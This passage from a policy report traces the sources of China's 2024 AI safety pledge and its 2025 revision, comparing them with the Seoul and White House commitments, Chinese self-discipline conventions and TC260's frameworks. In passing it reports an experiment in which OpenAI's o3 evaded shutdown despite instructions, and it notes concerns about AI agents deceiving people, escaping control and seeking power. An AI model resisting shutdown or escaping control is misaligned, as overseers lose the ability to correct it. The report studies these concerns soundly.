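Several phrases in the English version of the commitments are closer to the Western texts than the Chinese wording is. CAICT published the July 2025 revision in both languages side by side, so the differences are easy to trace.

| Chinese | Literal meaning | Published English | Western wording | Effect of the translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
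| 功能 | Functions | Capabilities | Capabilities | Closer |
| 安全隐患 | Hidden safety hazards | Security vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities | Closer |
| 应对 | Response | Mitigation | Mitigation | Closer |
| 防控 | Prevention and control | Mitigation | Mitigation | Closer |
| 公开披露 | Publicly disclose | Provide clear information | Publicly report | Further away |
| 滥用 | Misuse or abuse | Abuse | Misuse | Further away |

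"Response" and "mitigation" differ somewhat in meaning. In CAICT's risk report, 应对 (response) covers every way of dealing with a risk, whether avoiding, reducing, accepting or insuring against it. Mitigation is only one of these, and CAICT has a separate word for it, 缓解.

The English translation of the new commitment on international cooperation makes its wording look closer to the Seoul commitments than it is. In English, the companies contribute to exchanging best practices in "risk identification, assessment, and mitigation". The same five words appear in the Seoul signatories' promise to contribute to best practice and science. In Chinese, the companies share their experience of identifying, assessing, preventing and controlling risks, which is the usual risk-management sequence.

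The "sometimes identical" wording that Singer noticed cannot include this phrase, because he wrote six months before the revision. The translator may have just chosen the usual English terms. The last two rows of the table are evidence against a systematic effort to imitate Seoul's wording, since a translator with that aim would have written "publicly" and "misuse".

The preamble copies wording directly from Xi's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023). Its December 2024 English text repeats the phrase "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" unchanged, and its July 2025 Chinese text shares 19 consecutive characters with the initiative's Chinese version.

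Such repetition was common in Chinese documents on AI. TC260's September 2024 framework, reprinted in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2025), starts by calling AI "a new area of human development", as the initiative does. Quoting Xi's initiative shows political alignment but is weak evidence of where the commitments came from. No commitment has as long a match with a Western text, but the comparison favours the Chinese source because translation breaks up phrases shared with Western texts.

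### Four promises missing from the pledge

The pledge omits Seoul's thresholds, its promise to halt, its outside evaluators, and its protection of unreleased model weights. The White House list includes the last two but not the first two, so a drafter who used only that list would not have had to remove the thresholds or the promise to halt.

CAICT knew about all four, however, and its December 2024 risk report recommends versions of three:

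- If a high-priority risk would seriously affect a particular use and cannot soon be reduced, a company should consider postponing or cancelling deployment.
- Companies can bring in outside testers to monitor a model's safety once it is in use.
- They can encrypt a model's core parameters and weights against theft.

The report even contains something like a threshold. To decide whether a system is ready for a particular setting, a company should compare the risk left after precautions with the level it has decided to accept. Seoul signatories similarly promise to go ahead only if the "residual risks" stay below their thresholds. But CAICT's advice covers any kind of risk, from lawsuits to social disorder. It does not require companies to define catastrophic dangers in advance, and it does not mention stopping a model's development.

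The pledge therefore commits companies to less than CAICT, the institute that drafted it, was recommending in the same month. CAICT knew of the stronger measures and supported them, so the most likely explanation is that it limited the pledge to what it expected 17 companies to sign, although no published account of the drafting confirms this.

CAICT's description of the Seoul pledge in its January 2026 report makes the two pledges look more alike than they are. CAICT writes that the Seoul signatories promised to complete specified tests before release, but does not mention the thresholds it had described in 2024.

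The pledge makes no promise about labelling AI-generated content. The 2026 report treats labels as part of legal compliance, alongside the safety filing for chatbots. If the drafters saw labels the same way in 2024, they had little reason to include them in a voluntary pledge.

### Risk baselines and risk thresholds

Under the first commitment, companies "define realistic safety risk baselines". The Chinese phrase is 符合实际需求的安全风险基线, meaning safety risk baselines that fit actual needs. "Realistic" suggests a limit that a company can achieve, while the Chinese suggests one suited to the company's business.

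A threshold sets a maximum level of danger, while a security baseline (安全基线) usually means the minimum settings and safeguards that a system must have. The pledge inserts 风险 (risk) into this familiar term, so its version could mean either a minimum standard for managing risk or a maximum level of risk.

CAICT's own usage favours the minimum-standard reading. Its risk report used 阈值, the ordinary Chinese word for a threshold, to describe the Seoul thresholds, so the drafters had that word available and chose another. The same report uses 风险基线 (risk baselines) for the reference points against which developers can test their models with Project Moonshot, a Singaporean toolkit, and this use has no connection with halting development.

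By January 2026 CAICT was using 安全基线 in both senses. In a passage on designing models, it means a common set of security requirements and entry standards to apply from the planning stage. In a passage on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, it refers to a system that is effectively a threshold, since it allows the company to deploy only models rated medium risk or lower.

The phrase in the pledge is more likely a term from Chinese security management than a softened translation of "threshold". The pledge has none of the Seoul paragraph's other requirements, such as explaining how the company chose its limit or giving examples of intolerable situations. Some of these might have survived if the drafters had started from that paragraph and weakened it. But the wording is open enough that one signatory could set a baseline for how often its chatbot must refuse forbidden questions, and another could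 set one for help with biological weapons.

### Promises missing from the Western texts

The clause on open-source models shows a difference in business as well as wording. Both Western texts call for protecting unreleased weights but include nothing specific about models whose weights anyone can download. The Chinese pledge covers open-source releases but not the protection of weights. Its Chinese wording is also narrower than the English "open-source initiatives", because it calls for corresponding safety measures when a company open-sources something.

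Those measures could concern ordinary software flaws as much as dangerous capabilities. CAICT's risk report mentions security holes found in October 2024 in several open-source AI projects, including LocalAI. Some of these holes could let an attacker run code remotely.

Data poisoning is also missing from both Western texts, but CAICT's report lists it among the attacks covered in a January 2024 NIST publication, so the idea isn't necessarily Chinese. The report also warns that poisoned data can make a model produce errors, biased answers or illegal content, which connects a technical problem to the content rules.

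In the Chinese text of the data commitment, the companies also promise to prevent 非法输出 (illegal output) by their models. The phrase refers to leaks, because grammatically, what the models must not output is trade secrets, users' private information and the files they upload. A reader who knows the content rules could mistake it for a reference to banned political speech. The English phrase "unauthorized outputs" is vaguer, but conveys the intended idea of a leak.

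On infrastructure, the Western texts are narrower and more demanding than the pledge. They focus on preventing the theft of model weights, including by insiders, and call for inviting outsiders to look for flaws. In the pledge, the Chinese companies promise to protect the whole system and look for flaws themselves.

The tests in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law have no counterpart in either Western text. Four of these five fields also appear in the opening passage of CAICT's risk report, which lists industry, medicine, education, transport, finance and culture as areas that AI is improving. The English version of the pledge calls its five fields "critical domains", but the Chinese version just calls them 场景 (settings). The five fields look like a list of promising markets, and the companies pledge to check that their models are safe and reliable enough to sell there.

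### What changed in July 2025

The revision barely changed the first five commitments. It corrected the English "user-uploaded database" to "knowledge base" to match the Chinese, and changed "safety" to "security and safety" in many places. The substantial changes are in the sixth commitment, on research, and the new seventh, on international cooperation.

The seventh commitment brings the Chinese text closer to the White House list. Its promise to share good practice partly covers information sharing, a White House commitment otherwise missing from the Chinese text. Its passage on public education and skills training also has a counterpart in the full text of the eighth White House commitment, which includes support for training students and workers and for helping citizens understand the technology. Seoul's shortened list leaves out that support.

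This could mean the drafters went back to the White House text. But the commitment uses the vocabulary of Chinese diplomacy. It refers to the "intelligence divide" and 普惠 (benefits that reach everyone), a word that also appears in the title of a Chinese plan for AI capacity-building at the United Nations. CAICT's risk report had recommended taking that plan further. Sharing and training are also such common themes that these matches are generic.

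In the sixth commitment, the companies now promise to assess the misuse of AI in frontier fields and to guard against it in 高危场景 (high-risk scenarios). CAICT's 2026 report uses that term for coal mines and the control of power grids. Misuse is a central concern of both Western texts, and a foreign reader will probably think of weapons. The report partly supports that reading, since it calls chemistry and biology high-risk fields when discussing tests for hidden abilities. A company could keep the promise by considering either kind of risk.

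The July revision replaced the December passage on bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots with wording about people misusing AI. Neither language version of the July text mentions the dropped topics. The December passage was vague, but it was the only place where the companies had acknowledged that an AI system might escape human control.

CAICT announced the revision as an advance in preventing frontier risks and did not explain the deletion. It was still interested in the problem six months later, when its report described experiments in which models resisted being shut down. In one of them, OpenAI's o3 evaded shutdown in 7 of 100 tests even though researchers had told it to allow the shutdown.

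## Whether the pledge follows China's tradition of industry self-discipline conventions

CAICT already knew how to bring rival companies together behind a joint promise before the Seoul summit. In July 2021 its intellectual property centre drafted a convention against monopolistic behaviour, and 33 technology firms signed it at a conference in Beijing. The signatories included Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, Baidu and iFlytek, according to the South China Morning Post's *Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and 30 other Big Tech firms sign voluntary antitrust 'self-discipline' pledge*. All five signed the AI pledge three years later.

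The 2021 document was a self-discipline convention (自律公约), a type of public pledge that Chinese industry associations have organised for more than two decades. If the December 2024 pledge belongs to this tradition, domestic precedent is enough to explain its form, although its content might still have foreign sources.

### How a self-discipline convention works

An industry association or a research institute attached to a ministry usually writes a self-discipline convention, sometimes with help from large companies. It then collects signatures and administers the convention. Under the Internet Society of China's *Public Pledge of Self-Regulation and Professional Ethics for China's Internet Industry* (2002), the society tells members about laws and policies, checks that they keep their promises, and reports their "wishes and requirements" to the government. The *China Internet Network Copyright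 Self-Discipline Convention*, translated by DigiChina, gives its organiser the same duties.

Companies that sign gain a route to officials. They may also gain some goodwill. In 2021, for example, the industry ministry (MIIT) and the Internet Society gave the signatories of the antitrust convention a plaque. Without passing a new law, officials gain help enforcing their rules and a public promise they can quote if a company misbehaves.

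Governments organised the White House and Seoul commitments too, but these differ more from Chinese conventions in what happens after signing. Each Seoul signatory agreed to write its own framework, whereas the members of a Chinese convention sign a common text that a state-linked body stays in charge of. Many of the Chinese promises also repeat laws that already bind the companies.

### The internet industry's pledge of 2002

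The Internet Society launched its pledge on 16 March 2002, and more than 300 organisations soon signed, including government offices and universities, according to Government Technology's *China Internet Portals Sign Pact*. Local regulators helped recruit companies. Tencent (2002) announced that it had signed on 29 June with 20 other Guangdong firms, at an event that the provincial communications administration helped organise.

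The best-known foreign signatory was Yahoo, through its China office. Nearly all the other signatories appeared to be based in China, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *New regulations require Internet companies to censor news* (2002).

The pledge has 31 articles. Websites promise not to publish information that could endanger state security or social stability, and to remove such material when users post it. Internet access providers promise to block sites that spread it. Other articles cover privacy, hacking, fair competition and international cooperation. Members can report one another to the Internet Society, which can investigate, announce its findings to the other members and expel an offender.

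This pledge's article on harmful information begins with a promise to obey the state's existing rules, so the pledge did not foreshadow content regulation. The voluntary promises and the binding rules developed side by side. CPJ reported new binding rules on online news in the same story as Yahoo's signing of the pledge. In December 2003 the portals Sina, Sohu and NetEase, with dozens of other news sites, signed a further pledge to accept government administration and public supervision, according to CECC, a US commission that monitors human rights and law in China.

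### AIIA's pledge of 2019

AIIA published its own draft convention on 31 May 2019 and invited comments until the end of June. New America's *Chinese AI Alliance Drafts Self-Discipline 'Joint Pledge'* (2019) describes AIIA as apparently "pseudo-official". AIIA had more than 250 ordinary members at the time. Its 29 vice-chairs included Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and 360, which all later signed the December 2024 pledge. The 2019 draft has no list of signatories, and New America was unsure whether every member would sign a final version.

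Several ideas in the later commitments were already in this draft:

- Companies should evaluate the risks of AI systems, which should operate safely throughout their life cycle.
- People should be able to supervise a system and take over promptly, to avoid "loss of system control".
- Algorithms should not discriminate against users by race, gender, age or religion.
- Companies should educate the public, retrain workers whom AI replaces and narrow the "intelligence gap".
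- They should cooperate across borders and keep studying the potential risks of AI.

The fourth item explains the July 2025 revision's promises on public education and skills training more simply than the White House commitments do, because AIIA made similar proposals four years before the White House did. The draft also shows that AIIA was worried about losing control of AI systems five years before its members promised to study "uncontrollable elements".

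But the draft contains nothing on red-teaming, testing before each release, penetration tests or telling the public about a model's capabilities and limitations. These practical promises make up much of the December 2024 pledge, so AIIA must have added them later from another source.

Two other sets of Chinese principles appeared within weeks of AIIA's draft. One was the Beijing AI Principles, which several research institutes and universities issued on 25 May with an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, according to China Daily's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019). The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), whose lead drafter was Zeng Yi, encourage research on the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence.

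On 17 June a national expert committee published eight principles of its own, which Sun Yat-sen University (2024) reprints. The committee asked developers to have a strong sense of self-discipline and called for continuing research on the risks of more advanced AI. Experts expected the principles to guide scientists and lawmakers, according to China Daily's *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (2019). Neither document is strictly a self-discipline convention, because experts and institutions set out principles for the whole field and companies did not individually sign up. They do show that Chinese concern about advanced AI had reached official documents by 2019.

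### The platforms' promises of 2021

The promises Chinese internet companies made in April 2021 to obey the law were voluntary in name only. On 10 April the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its dominance of online retail. Three days later SAMR and other agencies summoned 34 internet companies and gave them a month to correct any illegal behaviour. SAMR also asked each company to make its promise publicly, and posted the statements on its website that week, according to Slaughter and May's *Record-breaking Antitrust Fine* (2021).

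Each company wrote its own statement. Baidu promised not to make monopoly agreements and to report large mergers, while JD.com promised never to make merchants choose between it and a rival, according to Global Times' *Baidu, ByteDance and 10 other e-giants sign commitment letters to obey regulations* (2021). Caixin's *China's Market Regulator Publishes Tech Firms' Vows of Virtue* (2021) reports that ByteDance promised to remove shoddy goods and unsafe food from its short-video platforms. A Bloomberg report in Daily Maverick (2021) called the statements vaguely worded and noted that they did not outline specific actions.

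Meituan's promise to change its conduct did little to protect it from regulators. The company said it would not unreasonably force merchants to "pick one of two" platforms, according to Caixin's *Meituan, ByteDance Pledge to Comply With China's Antitrust Laws* (2021). In the same month, SAMR opened a case against Meituan over that practice, as the regulator told a United Nations competition meeting (SAMR, 2021). The eventual fine was 3.442 billion yuan, according to *互联网反垄断与投资影响报告（2021）* (Wang, Zhang and Sun, 2022).

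The convention that CAICT drafted came in July, between the promises and the fine. Most of its 14 clauses dealt with subjects that antitrust law already covered, such as price-fixing and exclusive dealing. A committee of the Internet Society was to supervise and inspect the signatories, according to Brattle's *China Competition Policy & IP Monthly Update* (2021). In October SAMR proposed detailed guidelines for the largest platforms, covering matters from fair competition to risk assessment and security audits, according to Mok's summary in *Guidelines for Implementing Entity Responsibilities of Internet Platforms* (2021).

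Regulators still obtain promises by summoning companies. In August 2025, weeks after SAMR summoned major platforms, Meituan, JD.com, Taobao and Ele.me promised to limit aggressive discounts (Cheng 2025, *Platforms to rein in aggressive discounting*). Singer and Concordia AI describe no comparable summons before the AI pledge of December 2024. In that respect, the AI pledge is closer to the July 2021 convention, which CAICT also drafted, than to the promises SAMR demanded in April.

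### Features the documents share

| | Internet Society, 2002 | AIIA draft, 2019 | Promises to SAMR, April 2021 | CAICT convention, July 2021 | AI pledge, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Internet Society of China | AIIA, which CAICT runs | SAMR | CAICT and the Internet Society | AIIA, which CAICT runs |
| Layout | 31 articles in four chapters | Preamble, 18 articles in four chapters | A statement from each company | 14 clauses in five chapters | Preamble and six commitments |
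| Signatories | More than 300 | None listed | 34 | 33 | 17, as a first group |
| Supervision | The public and the Internet Society | Society | SAMR and the public | A committee of the Internet Society | "All stakeholders" |
| Penalties in the text | Notice to members, expulsion | None | None, but SAMR threatened severe punishment | None reported | None |

The Chinese wording behind the last phrase in the supervision row is traditional, although the phrase sounds like Western corporate language in English. In the Chinese text of the July 2025 revision, which CnAISDA members issued, companies accept supervision from 社会各界 (all sectors of society). The 2002 pledge uses the same expression where members promise to accept supervision and criticism. The first AI pledge probably used it too, since its English preamble nearly matches the revision's.

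The pledge's layout is less typical of the tradition. The conventions of 2002, 2019 and 2021 have chapters and articles like a law, while the December 2024 pledge is a short list of commitments, like the White House's. Short lists have Chinese precedents too. The Internet Society of China's *Pledge of Self-Discipline for Internet News Information Services* (2003) consists of a preamble and numbered promises.

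AIIA also changed its document's name from 公约 (convention) in 2019 to 承诺 (commitments) in 2024. This slightly strengthens the case that Seoul influenced the title, although the companies that SAMR summoned in 2021 had also called their promises 承诺.

### Whether AIIA's earlier work led to regulation

Singer argues that AIIA has tended to get involved before regulation. He writes that in 2019 and 2020, working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and created the self-discipline pledge, and that this work laid the foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. He does not name any provisions that carried over. The table compares AIIA's 2019 draft with requirements in the later rules, most of them as reported by Carnegie Endowment (2023).

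| Requirement in the later rules | Closest passage in AIIA's 2019 draft |
|---|---|
| No excessive price discrimination by algorithms | No discrimination by race, gender, nationality, age or religion |
| Protection for workers whose schedules an algorithm sets | Retraining for workers whom AI replaces |
| Conspicuous labels on AI-generated content | None |
| Respect for people's rights over their likeness | General protection of personal information |
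| Filing with a government registry of algorithms | None, though systems should be traceable and verifiable |
| Ethics reviews within companies | Ethics reviews |

Only the last requirement is a close match. Article 7 of the rules on recommendation algorithms requires companies to set up ethics reviews, which AIIA had proposed in 2019. But ethics review is a common idea, and AIIA's draft lacks the provisions that made the rules distinctive, such as labels and the registry.

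In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) instead links the origins of the algorithm rules to official concern about the news app Toutiao, and those of the deepfake rules to face-swap videos that caught the public's attention. Between 2017 and 2020, concern about deepfakes spread through the bureaucracy while regulators took temporary measures against particular uses. He also credits investigative journalists and companies with shaping the rules.

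The two accounts are partly compatible. Sheehan says regulators asked policy analysts and "government-adjacent technical organizations" to explore possible rules, and CAICT and AIIA fit that description well. Their recommendations may have had more influence than the 2019 pledge, which is the only part of their work tested in the table. AIIA was probably one of several contributors, and the evidence does not justify the word "foundation".

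The other cases offer little evidence that pledges foreshadow regulation. The 2002 pledge repeated existing content rules, and the 2021 promises repeated antitrust law during a campaign already under way. New guidelines did follow in 2021, but the campaign explains both the guidelines and the promises. Regulators' current actions are therefore a better guide to future Chinese AI law than the existence of a pledge.

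Pledges also serve as a step towards law outside China. The companies that made the White House commitments said they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

### Foreign content in a Chinese form

The pledge's traditional form is very little evidence of where its content came from, because drafters could have copied every promise from the Seoul commitments and still added AIIA's usual preamble, invited society to supervise and listed the first signatories. The form counts only against the narrower claim that China needed a foreign example to think of a joint company pledge.

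The domestic precedents may also contain foreign ideas. Xinhua's *China addresses building ethical AI* (2019) reports that Chen Xiaoping, whom China's national AI association had appointed to draw up ethical guidelines, said in June 2019 that China welcomed a global perspective. Chinese writers on AI safety already knew the Asilomar Principles, which mostly Western researchers had drawn up in 2017. AIIA did not list the sources for its 2019 draft, so nobody can say which parts came from abroad. Tracing a 2024 promise back to that draft would therefore not prove that the idea began in China.

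AIIA also brought foreign practices into a later project. In March 2024, CAICT and Concordia AI began collecting examples of good practice in managing frontier risks through AIIA's committee on safety governance. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* lists the subjects, which included red-teaming, the security of model weights, vulnerability reporting and 负责任扩展策略 (responsible scaling policies). The last term apparently refers to frameworks like Anthropic's. AIIA's organisers were thus asking Chinese companies about Western-style frameworks two months before the Seoul summit and nine months before the pledge, so their request to signatories in early 2025 was not the first.

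The drafters could have included stricter promises of this kind while keeping the Chinese form. The 2021 antitrust convention listed specific practices that companies had to avoid. In December 2025, eight platforms, including JD.com, Meituan and Douyin, signed a six-point pledge on responsible AI with Beijing's consumer association, after a three-month investigation into issues such as undisclosed AI-generated presenters. The pledge sets "compliance red lines", according to MLex's *Chinese platforms sign first responsible-AI pledge after probe flags oversight gaps* (2025). Those limits concern consumer protection, not catastrophic risk, but they show that a Chinese industry pledge can forbid things outright. The tradition of self-discipline conventions therefore does not explain why the December 2024 pledge lacks red lines; the drafters chose to leave them out.

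## Whether Party and state directives prompted the pledge

In July 2024, the Communist Party's Third Plenum called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI". Five months later, seventeen companies signed AIIA's pledge. AIIA works under the industry ministry (MIIT). If the directive prompted the pledge, the Seoul commitments might explain some of the wording but not why CAICT organised a pledge.

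The Seoul commitments came in May and the plenum in July, so the December pledge could have been a response to either or both. Better evidence that the plenum prompted the pledge would be a reference to the plenum by CAICT, wording in the pledge that otherwise appears only in Party documents, or signs that MIIT was acting on the directive.

### From a Party resolution to an industry pledge

The directive, 建立人工智能安全监管制度 ("establish an AI safety oversight system"), is a single clause in a long resolution. It specifies no ministry, deadline or type of rule, and official bodies supply the missing details in stages.

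The study guide excerpted in Interpret: China's *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution* explains the clause to officials. Two publishers under the Party's propaganda and personnel departments produced it. The guide gives three reasons for overseeing AI. The technology is advancing quickly and could disrupt jobs, law, ethics, privacy and international relations. High-quality growth requires China to avoid the old mistake of "development first, governance later". China also needs an oversight system to take part in, and lead, global AI governance.

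Ministries and regulators then act within their own fields, and standards committees write the technical detail, as TC260 did after the generative AI measures of 2023. The outcome is harder to predict when a clause is as brief as the plenum's. In early 2025 Concordia AI was certain that the authorities would implement it, but was unsure whether they would use a national AI law, new institutions or standards.

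In the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework (September 2024), TC260 called for guiding and supporting industry associations in writing "self-regulation conventions that exceed regulatory requirements". *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the third version by the state broadcaster CNR, still lists industry self-discipline alongside government regulation and companies' own responsibility. Tang Ning, of a Chinese cybersecurity industry alliance, told CNR that associations can collect good examples, share incident reports and draft group standards that may become national ones.

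TC260's request is a closer precedent for the pledge than the plenum's clause. The clause uses the word 监管, which normally means state supervision, and the study guide's answer on AI does not mention voluntary promises by companies.

### What CAICT cited

Other Chinese writers openly connected their work to the plenum. In December 2024, the month of the pledge, an official at a think tank with close ties to the security authorities published an essay on AI and national security. Concordia AI reports that the official called AI safety a "key area of work for the next five years" because the plenum had included it. The official also rejected "development first, governance later", a phrase from the study guide.

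The China AI Industry Alliance pledge mentions neither the plenum nor any other Party meeting. The preface to CAICT's risk report of the same month instead cites Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. CAICT is willing to cite domestic orders. Its January 2026 report, for example, opens with the State Council's instructions on "AI+", a campaign to spread AI through the economy. If CAICT had organised the pledge in response to the plenum, it could have gained political credit by saying so.

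This is only modest evidence against the directive's influence, because CAICT also wanted foreigners to read the pledge, and citing a Party resolution would have done little to persuade them.

The pledge's slogan, about using high-level safety to support high-quality development, comes from the Party. The Central Economic Work Conference, an annual meeting at which Chinese leaders set economic policy, used almost the same wording in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit and seven months before the plenum. The slogan shows that the drafters used approved language, but not which instruction, if any, they were following.

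Some of the preamble's other phrases were CAICT's own. The Chinese text of the July 2025 revision opens by describing a wave of AI sweeping the globe, in the same words that open CAICT's December 2024 survey of AI development. Another phrase, about technology releasing a "value dividend", closely resembles one in the risk report's preface. CAICT's staff apparently reused their standard openings.

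If a text from the leadership influenced the pledge, Xi's initiative is a better candidate than the plenum. It came seven months before Seoul, CAICT cited it, and the pledge repeats some of its wording. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) traces the proposal for an AI oversight system to the initiative, so the plenum was partly repeating existing policy.

### The industry ministry and its rival

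MIIT set up a committee on AI standards in the same month as the pledge. According to Concordia AI, the committee published a draft plan in March 2025 for standards on subjects including data, infrastructure, models and applications, and aimed to finish them in two to three years. The pledge covers many of the same subjects, so it could have prepared companies for the ministry's coming standards.

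The CAC acted first, beginning a "self-discipline initiative" on data security, model compliance and ethics in late August 2024, as China Media Project notes. TC260's framework followed about two weeks later. By December, MIIT had a reason to show that it was also active in AI safety, and the plenum had made the subject more valuable to both bodies. No published document shows that rivalry between MIIT and the CAC led to the pledge, but it would explain why an MIIT think tank organised one when a body under the CAC had just called for self-discipline conventions.

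AIIA and CAICT had begun collecting examples of frontier risk management, and had launched their safety benchmark, before either Seoul or the plenum. The plenum's directive therefore did not start AIIA's interest in the subject, though it may have made it easier to recruit companies or win the ministry's approval.

In its notice on the July 2025 revision by CnAISDA members, CAICT wrote that China "actively promotes" (积极推动) voluntary safety commitments by leading AI companies. This suggests official encouragement, though CAICT did not name a ministry or an order.

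### The pledge beside TC260's first framework

The first framework allows a more specific test than the plenum's clause because it is long enough to compare with the pledge. In it, TC260 lists risks from AI technology itself and from its use, proposes countermeasures, and advises developers, service providers and users.

| December 2024 pledge | TC260's framework, September 2024 | Main difference |
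|---|---|---|
| Information on a model's capabilities, applicable fields and limitations | Providers should publicise capabilities, limitations, target users and use cases | Target users are missing from the pledge |
| Risks explained in model documents and service agreements | Precautions and prohibited uses explained in contracts or service agreements | Prohibited uses are missing from the pledge |
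| Simulation and red-teaming before release or update | Regular tests, with methods such as sandbox simulation | Red-teaming is missing from the framework |
| Detection of data poisoning | Poisoning listed as a risk, with filtering of bad data | Generic match |
| Research on "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots | Risk that AI becomes uncontrollable in future | Agents and robots are missing from the framework |

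The transparency commitment matches the framework most closely. Both texts list capabilities, uses and limitations, and then immediately address explaining risks in service agreements, which the pledge promises and the framework recommends. The White House and Seoul commitments also cover capabilities, uses and limitations but do not mention service agreements. This strengthens the case that the transparency commitment came from domestic documents, either this framework or the generative AI rules, which already required providers to disclose limitations.

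The framework is an unlikely source of the red-teaming commitment, but the commitment on agents could have come from other official publications. Concordia AI describes two from 2024. In July, Xinhua published an article on agents that deceive people or escape control, and in November the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, ran a page of expert essays on AI oversight, including one about agents.

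Before the July 2025 revision, the framework had also encouraged companies to join international exchanges and share good practice, which is the core of the revision's seventh commitment.

### Three versions of the framework

Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) describes the first two versions of the framework as carrying out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and does not mention the plenum. The table shows how the main subjects developed.

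| | 1.0, September 2024 | 2.0, September 2025 | 3.0, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Weapons, cyberattacks | Extremists' access to weapons knowledge, malicious versions of open models | Automated cyberattacks on a larger scale |
| Loss of control | AI might seize control from humans | A sudden leap in intelligence, emergency controls | AI that improves itself, a separate scheme for agents |
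| Content | Ideological security, "cognitive warfare" | Continued priority for content risks | Content identification as one of the main tools |
| Grading | Registration above a threshold of computing and reasoning capacity | Three factors for grading risk | An appendix on grading, with measures matched to the level of risk |

The first version already covered the main Western concerns. TC260 warned that AI might help non-experts make biological weapons, and that it might copy itself, gather resources and seek power. It recommended keeping sensitive data about weapons out of training sets. But it listed loss of control last among the risks, well after the risk that false or illegal content could threaten "ideological security".

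Version 2.0 discussed the same dangers more fully. It described how terrorists could use an AI system's ability to look up outside information to obtain weapons knowledge, according to Sheehan and Singer. It suggested "circuit breakers" and one-click controls to stop a system in extreme situations. It also made preventing loss of control a governing principle. An expert commentary on the regulator's website linked that principle to threats to human survival, The Straits Times reports. Sheehan and Singer still expected control of political content to come first.

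The new rubric graded a risk by the intelligence of the system, what people use it for and how widely they use it. The same model could get a low risk grade in a museum guide and a high one in the control room of a power grid. A Western capability threshold, by contrast, depends on what the model can do, regardless of who uses it. The Chinese rubric counts capability under the system's intelligence, but its purpose is to help regulators in each industry set suitable rules. Like the companies' pledge, it does not specify a point at which a developer must halt.

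Agents had become a central subject by the third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which has an appendix on managing their risks. The framework also warns in its preface that self-improving AI might develop faster than people can anticipate or control. According to China Daily, law professor Wen Yuheng told state television that regulators may use the framework as a benchmark even though it is not mandatory.

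Officials also described stronger checks than those in the companies' pledge. Li Yangchun, of a research institute that helped draft the framework, told CNR that assessments would combine companies' own reviews with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. An official at the CAC's technical centre admitted that routine specialist tests were still lacking for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. The companies had promised work on data poisoning and open-source safety almost two years earlier.

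### Official steps after the pledge

The Party and the government continued to address AI safety after December 2024. On 25 February 2025 the government released a new national emergency plan that lists AI safety among the risks to monitor, along with animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Three days later the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials, held a study session. It grouped AI with disaster prevention and food safety, and favoured acting before harm occurs. Concordia AI sees both steps as building on the plenum.

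These steps came too late to prompt the first pledge, but they could have influenced the July 2025 revision. TC260 had also proposed standards on loss of control in January 2025. If AIIA's promises closely followed official priorities, the revision should have included more about AI escaping human control. Instead, it dropped the reference to "uncontrollable elements" two months before TC260 made preventing loss of control a principle. CAICT evidently had considerable freedom to decide what to ask of companies.

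Content remained important to the ministry too. In July 2026 a research centre led by MIIT began recruiting companies to help build a safety benchmark for generative AI. Chen reports that the benchmark is meant to measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and to cover 31 risks in five categories. The generative AI standard that TC260 drafted also has 31 risks in five categories, so the centre was probably adopting that list, which includes neither weapons nor loss of control.

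In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents that do list "operational loss of control" as a risk and require developers to improve their ability to detect and block agents' improper behaviour. In September, the day before TC260 released its third framework, the state security minister warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times. He saw the danger as coming partly from foreign AI, which a pledge by Chinese developers could do little about.

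### Foreign ideas in official documents

The ideas behind the pledge could have come from abroad even if the Party had ordered it directly. The study guide cites American safety standards, European regulation and Britain's 2023 summit as evidence that countries take AI safety seriously. It uses these examples to argue that China should lead and does not recommend copying them, but their inclusion shows that officials explained the plenum's clause partly by citing events abroad.

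TC260's first framework contains much stronger evidence of borrowing. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI described models that could make it easier for "non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, or use" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also described models that could enable cyberattacks against "a wide range of potential targets" by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. TC260's framework uses the same four verbs to describe what non-experts could do with such weapons, then describes cyberattacks in nearly the same terms. Both passages start with risks to national security, economic security and public health, in that order.

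A translator could have chosen some of the English words to match the American text, but is unlikely to have created the whole sequence. TC260 almost certainly worked from that text, or from something that quoted it, and made small changes such as adding missiles. The match is more distinctive than any between the companies' pledge and a Western document.

Experts who explained the framework to Chinese readers also drew on foreign warnings. According to Concordia AI, researchers at Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national lab, quoted Geoffrey Hinton and a joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists in Venice. Advisers like these gave officials access to the international debate.

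AIIA's drafters could therefore have picked up foreign ideas from a Chinese state document without consulting the Seoul commitments. But the passage that TC260 most clearly borrowed, on weapons and cyberattacks, has no counterpart in the pledge. The pledge most closely matches the framework on disclosure and service agreements, which the drafters could equally have taken from the generative AI rules.

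## How Chinese experts carried frontier safety ideas between China and the West

Foreign ideas about frontier risk could also have reached AIIA's drafters through Chinese experts. By late 2024, a small group of Chinese scientists, policy scholars and executives, some of whom advised the Chinese government, had been meeting Western colleagues for a year to discuss severe AI risks. The meetings prove only that the two sides were in contact. The evidence of influence is stronger if a participant later used in China a term from one of the meetings, and stronger still if a Chinese document repeats sentences from a joint statement.

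### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

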